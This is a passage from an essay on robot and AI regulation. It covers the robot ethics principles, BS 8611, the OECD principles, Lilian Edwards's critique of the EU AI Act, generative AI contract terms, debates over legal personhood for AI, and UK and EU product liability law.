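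The weakness of the bargain is that bystanders never agreed to it. Schafer and Edwards hypothesise that people will interfere less with a robot that handles their data fairly. That is plausible for someone who covers a camera because they worry about privacy. It is much less plausible for vandals, whom designers should also plan for, because they are probably committing a crime already and are unlikely to know how the robot handles data.

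Some of the conflict is also avoidable. A notice on the robot could state that it detects heat in every direction but omit the sensors' locations, and the robot could stop when a sensor was blinded. Vandals could then immobilise the robot, but could less easily make it run someone over. This would not help a bystander who wants to step out of a camera's view, because they need to know which way the camera points.

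### The British Standard and the OECD principles

The clearest practical result of the Principles was a British Standard, BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and use of robots. Boden and colleagues say that it incorporates the Principles. Bryson (2016) wrote more cautiously that they had "heavily influenced" it. Her example was that it lists deception and anthropomorphism as ethical hazards. She had attended a few of the drafting meetings, and Winfield belonged to the working group, so the influence came at least partly through people who had written the Principles.

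The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the guide, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), on 30 April 2016 and replaced it with the current edition, BS 8611:2023, in March 2023. According to BSI (2023), the new edition revised parts of the guide to help users identify ethical risks. The edition covers psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones, and applies to a robot's whole lifecycle. It meets some of Boddington's concerns, although BSI calls these hazards ethical and leaves safety features to separate safety standards.

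Individual projects have used the Principles too. *Autonomous Visual Navigation A Biologically Inspired Approach* (2022) responds to each principle for a group of research robots, promising a manual off switch, a safe distance from people and protection against hacking. It also supports registration and licensing for future products.

Bryson has claimed a much larger influence, or at least priority. In a note of March 2023 she wrote that the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, were "these same five principles" in a slightly different order. She acknowledged that the OECD had replaced the rule on weapons with one on human wellbeing. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) supports her only in part:

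| Principle | Nearest OECD principle (2019) | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No match. |
| 2. Human responsibility and existing law | Human-centred values and fairness | Both cover law, rights and privacy. The OECD adds equality, social justice and labour rights. |
| 3. Safety and security | Robustness, security and safety | Close, but the OECD requires safety throughout a system's life. |
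| 4. Transparent machine nature | Transparency and explainability | Both want people to know they are dealing with a machine. The OECD adds explanations that let people challenge a decision, but does not single out the exploitation of vulnerable users. |
| 5. An identifiable responsible person | Accountability | Both hold people to account. The OECD does not ask for a named person for each system. |

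Four of the five have a recognisable counterpart, but even those are not close enough to be called "the same". The resemblance also does not show that the OECD drew on the Principles. In its account of the drafting, the OECD describes a group of more than fifty experts who met four times in 2018 and 2019, and does not mention the Principles. People writing rules for AI could easily arrive at safety, transparency and accountability on their own.

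The OECD text corrects two faults in the older one. It makes "AI actors" accountable, a term it defines to include organisations, whereas the group had written that responsibility would always fall on human beings. It also calls for continuous risk management and for records of data and decisions that would let people analyse what a system did. The neighbour injured by the care robot would have needed such records. When the OECD revised the text in 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that behaves in undesired ways. The group had suggested off-switches in 2011, though mainly to protect privacy.

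## Edwards on AI liability and legal personhood after 2017

In March 2022 Edwards wrote that "AI is not a product", which sounds like a rejection of Principle 3. She was discussing the European Union's draft AI Act, the first comprehensive attempt anywhere to regulate AI. In *Expert opinion*, Edwards (2022) welcomed the draft in principle but found four main problems with it, the first concerning responsibility. She wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute where she was on part-time secondment, and often says "we", so some of the views may be the institute's as well as hers.

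### Dishwashers and the draft AI Act

The draft followed the EU's 2008 product safety scheme and put most duties on the "provider", the body that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. Edwards thought this approach worked for dishwashers and toys, because the manufacturer knows best how to make them safe. "But AI is not a dishwasher", she wrote, and what people do with an AI system after the sale may matter as much as how the provider built it.

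Many AI systems change with new data and new uses, so their risks change too. Several companies may have contributed to one system, and the same system may serve very different purposes. A prison might use facial recognition to control who comes in, while a shop might use the same software to track customers for advertising. Some AI is only part of something larger. Facebook, for example, runs many systems at once, some belonging to other firms.

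Edwards gave an example of how a system can end up with no one responsible for it. A university researcher makes a new method of training models freely available online. A start-up uses it to train a model, and a cloud company builds the model into software and sells it to a government department for a public service. The draft Act might classify the system as "high-risk", and so require safeguards, only when the department starts to use it. By then the department may have no access to the model or its training data, and no legal right to change either. The cloud company can say it never intended a high-risk use.

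The draft gave few duties to the department in this example. It called such a body a "user", though Edwards, like others, preferred "deployer". She pointed out that the draft required human oversight of high-risk systems, which only the deployer can really organise because its staff work with the system. She wanted providers and deployers of general-purpose AI to share responsibility for checking it. Each one's duties would depend on its legal powers, practical control and access to data and models at each stage. She took the idea from data protection law, where courts had begun to divide responsibility among organisations handling the same data.

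Her main case study of general-purpose AI was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Other firms were building such models into products that the original developer neither supervised nor foresaw. EU governments had proposed an amendment that required anyone using general-purpose AI for a high-risk purpose to certify that it complied with the Act, and freed the original provider from responsibility. Edwards objected that this excused companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had the data, the models and the power to change them. At the very least, she argued, such deployers should have a right to see the training or testing data.

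Edwards conceded that dividing the duties would be difficult and did not propose an exact division. If two companies share a duty to check a system, each may assume the other has checked it. She was also writing mainly about safety checks, and shared duties of that kind do not determine whom an injured person can sue or for how much.

### Whether Edwards gave up the product approach

The rest of the opinion shows that Edwards did not think AI fell outside product law. Straight after the line about dishwashers, she calls AI systems "dynamic, not static products". She objected to rules that treat AI as finished once it is sold. She wants people to have individual redress for the harm AI does them, and lists "product liability rules" among the ways to provide it. She also suggests tying a company's liability under a reformed product liability law to whether it had carried out its duties under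 the AI Act.

She may still have changed her mind about part of Principle 3. The group's commentary compared robots to household appliances and toys, and in her 2022 opinion she used almost the same examples to show where the comparison fails. She does not mention the Principles there, so the link is an inference. She may instead have had this doubt all along, since in 2010 she asked what a maker should be responsible for after its robots had spent months "in the wild".

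### What the final Act changed

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the final text addresses much of her criticism on responsibility. It requires what it calls "deployers" of high-risk systems to monitor how the systems work, keep their logs and assign competent people to oversee them. Companies that make general-purpose models have their own duties, including giving technical information to firms that build on the models. Many other organisations had commented on the draft, so these changes are not evidence of Edwards's influence.

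The Act does not go as far as the joint responsibility Edwards wanted. A deployer that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use legally replaces the original provider for that system. The original provider must still cooperate and give reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A company can therefore avoid much of this duty by adding a sentence to its documentation that rules out such uses. The Act is better than the amendment Edwards criticised, but a deployer could still be responsible for a system it cannot properly inspect.

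### Who bears the risk of generative AI

The AI Act does not specify who pays when a model causes harm. Between a company and its customers, that depends largely on the contract, which the company normally writes. *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (2025), a study by Edwards and several colleagues, examined the early 2023 terms of thirteen services, including ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE.

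Nearly all the services gave users ownership of the model's output, but all of them left users with the risk that it infringed someone's copyright. ChatGPT's terms also required users to cover OpenAI's liability arising from their use of the service, while the terms for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, capped its provider's liability at 100 dollars. None of the companies acknowledged that the way it had trained its model might cause an infringement. Edwards and her colleagues thought that consumer law in many countries might well strike out such clauses, but only for users with the resources to go to court.

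Edwards and her colleagues concluded that the AI companies were presenting themselves as neutral platforms. Since about 2000, American and European law has protected companies from liability for other people's material that they host, often on condition that they remove unlawful material once they know about it. Edwards and her colleagues argued that this protection makes no sense for a company whose own model generates the material. They wanted the EU to extend its Digital Services Act to such models because the Act requires platforms to explain their rules and hear appeals. However, the Act also protects hosts from liability, and they did not explain how to extend the duties without the protection.

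The companies have since changed their terms, and the researchers called their results qualitative, but the pattern does not seem to have disappeared. Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework*, an August 2026 summary of newer American research, warns that one-sided terms can still act as "liability shields". Such terms bind only the people who accept them, so if a robot running on one of these models knocked down its owner's neighbour, its maker could not use the owner's contract against her.

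Bryson explained that Principle 3 should stop makers escaping liability by claiming that robots are unique. The companies in the study similarly tried to escape liability, but by claiming to be something familiar, a platform. Edwards and her colleagues do not make this comparison, as they do not discuss the Principles.

Edwards was still writing about providers' duties in 2026. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), a blog post for CREATe, a research centre at Glasgow University, she discussed the AI Act's rule that providers must make AI-generated content detectable. Anthropic had begun to put a hidden statistical pattern into text from its model Claude. Some writers complained that readers would think Claude had written texts it had only helped with. Edwards defended the company, which had openly said that the mark does not prove who wrote a text, and she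 blamed any wrong assumptions on "societal norms". She doubted that such labels achieve much, because unscrupulous people will evade them. Under Principle 4, makers should also be open about what is artificial, but this resemblance is an inference too, because her argument is about the wording of the Act.

### Legal personhood for AI

Edwards is not known to have commented directly on legal personhood for AI after 2017. Neither the 2022 opinion nor the study of contract terms discusses it. She and Lachlan Urquhart wrote the chapter on AI regulation in *Law, Policy and the Internet* (2026), a textbook they edited with Catalina Goanta. None of the book's chapter titles mentions personhood, though a chapter on regulation could easily touch on it.

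In their 2017 paper, Edwards and Schafer denied that robots hold rights. Edwards's later work is consistent with this, because in it she places every duty on a company, a public body or a person. That is only weak evidence of her current view on personhood, since someone could want both strict duties for providers and legal personhood for AI systems.

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, points out that the proposal alarmed people even though its purpose was to assign liability. The proposal is attractive because an injured person could claim against the robot without having to find out which of several humans had made a mistake.

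The Parliament's resolution also listed compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots as options. Since a robot has no money, most of the compensation would come from the insurance or the fund, and making the robot an electronic person would add very little to a scheme like Pagallo's "digital peculium". The register resembles the one the group sketched under Principle 5, but there is no evidence that the Parliament took it from there.

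Bryson replied later that year with two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, since legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties that the law can divide up, but they thought it would be a mistake. They argued that people whose rights an electronic person had violated would struggle to hold it to account, and that its makers could use it to avoid liability. In their view, this danger outweighed any moral interests of robots that personhood might protect, because it was very uncertain that robots had any.

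Companies also shield their owners, and the law tolerates this because companies usually have assets, insurance and directors whom a court can punish. The argument that electronic personhood would shield manufacturers is therefore very strong if the electronic person would replace the manufacturer as defendant, but much weaker if the manufacturer stays liable and the robot comes with its own fund. The Parliament did not specify which arrangement it meant. In an October 2020 resolution on liability for AI, it decided that legal personality was unnecessary.

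The Law Commission reopened the question of AI legal personality in a July 2025 discussion paper. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the paper made no proposals for reform but suggested that the option might become "increasingly salient" as AI advanced. The main reason for granting AI legal personality was to fill the gap where an AI system does harm and nobody is liable. Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025) quotes the Commission's observation that different kinds of legal person can have different "bundles of rights and obligations". Parliament could therefore make an AI system liable for damages without giving it the rights of a human being.

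Against legal personhood, the Commission noted that the law would need some way to punish an AI system that committed a crime. It also thought that existing systems "may not be sufficiently advanced to warrant this reform option", as Legal Cheek (2025) reports. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but its abilities may be the wrong test, since a company can be a legal person without any intelligence of its own. It matters far more to an injured person whether the new legal person has money to pay compensation.

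Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, takes a position between the two sides. He argues that existing law can handle short-term gaps in accountability, but that superintelligence might eventually force lawyers to rethink what law is. Even then, he suggests, legal personality may depend less on how intelligent machines are than on whether humans can keep control of their institutions.

### The Taskforce's 2026 statement

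In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gave its view of the current law on harm from AI in England and Wales. Its statement does not bind the courts, though they have cited its earlier ones. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce firmly rejected the idea that an AI system can itself be liable, because AI has no legal personality. It also concluded that English law can largely deal with such harm without a special liability regime. This is close to Edwards's view in 2010 that the law already had adequate models.

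Some details fit less well with her later work. The Taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way of dividing AI risks among businesses, but her study shows how one-sided contracts written by a model's developer can be, at least for consumers. The Taskforce also thinks that developers of general-purpose models will generally be less exposed in negligence when the harm comes from a later use that was unforeseeable or that another firm tested inadequately. This is a reasonable application of negligence, but it leaves much of the risk with the deployer, as the amendment she criticised in 2022 would have done. As far as is known, Edwards has not commented on the statement.

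The Taskforce found one large gap in strict liability. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 typically applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, so most standalone software is outside it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) likewise notes that the Act's definition of a product does not include software. A court could still decide that certain software counts as a product, and the Law Commission is reviewing the point.

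This can produce odd results. Suppose a program miscalculates a dose of medicine. If the program is inside a drug pump, the patient can claim against the pump's manufacturer without proving negligence. If the same program is an app on a nurse's phone, the patient probably has to prove negligence.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has closed this gap with its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which treats software as a product whether or not it comes inside a machine. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) explains that member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and that it covers products placed on the market from that date. The Directive does not apply in England and Wales, where the 1987 Act, based on the older European directive, remains in force.

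| | Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone software | Probably not a product. | A product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. |
| Learning after sale | The Act does not mention it. | Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. |
| Defects that appear later | The producer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. | The manufacturer loses that defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control. |
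| Proof | The injured person must prove the defect and that it caused the harm. | The same, but courts must presume either one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. |

The Directive addresses much of what Edwards objected to in the draft AI Act, since it treats AI as a product but doesn't assume the product is finished when it leaves the factory. The company whose care robot learned to speed through the hall could hardly defend itself by showing that the robot was slow when new. The neighbour would also have a better chance of winning, even without a full record of what the robot had learned.

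The Directive still does not cover some of the harms that concerned Edwards. One of her examples in 2022 was Uber's use of facial recognition to check drivers' identities, which could discriminate against drivers who were not white. The Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination. In *New product liability in the Age of AI*, de Boiscuille calls the reform an updated version of an old regime, broader in scope but still limited in its ability to compensate victims.

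A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault in using or developing AI, including some cases of discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Mason Hayes & Curran. A driver wrongly rejected by such a system would therefore have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or the national law of negligence.
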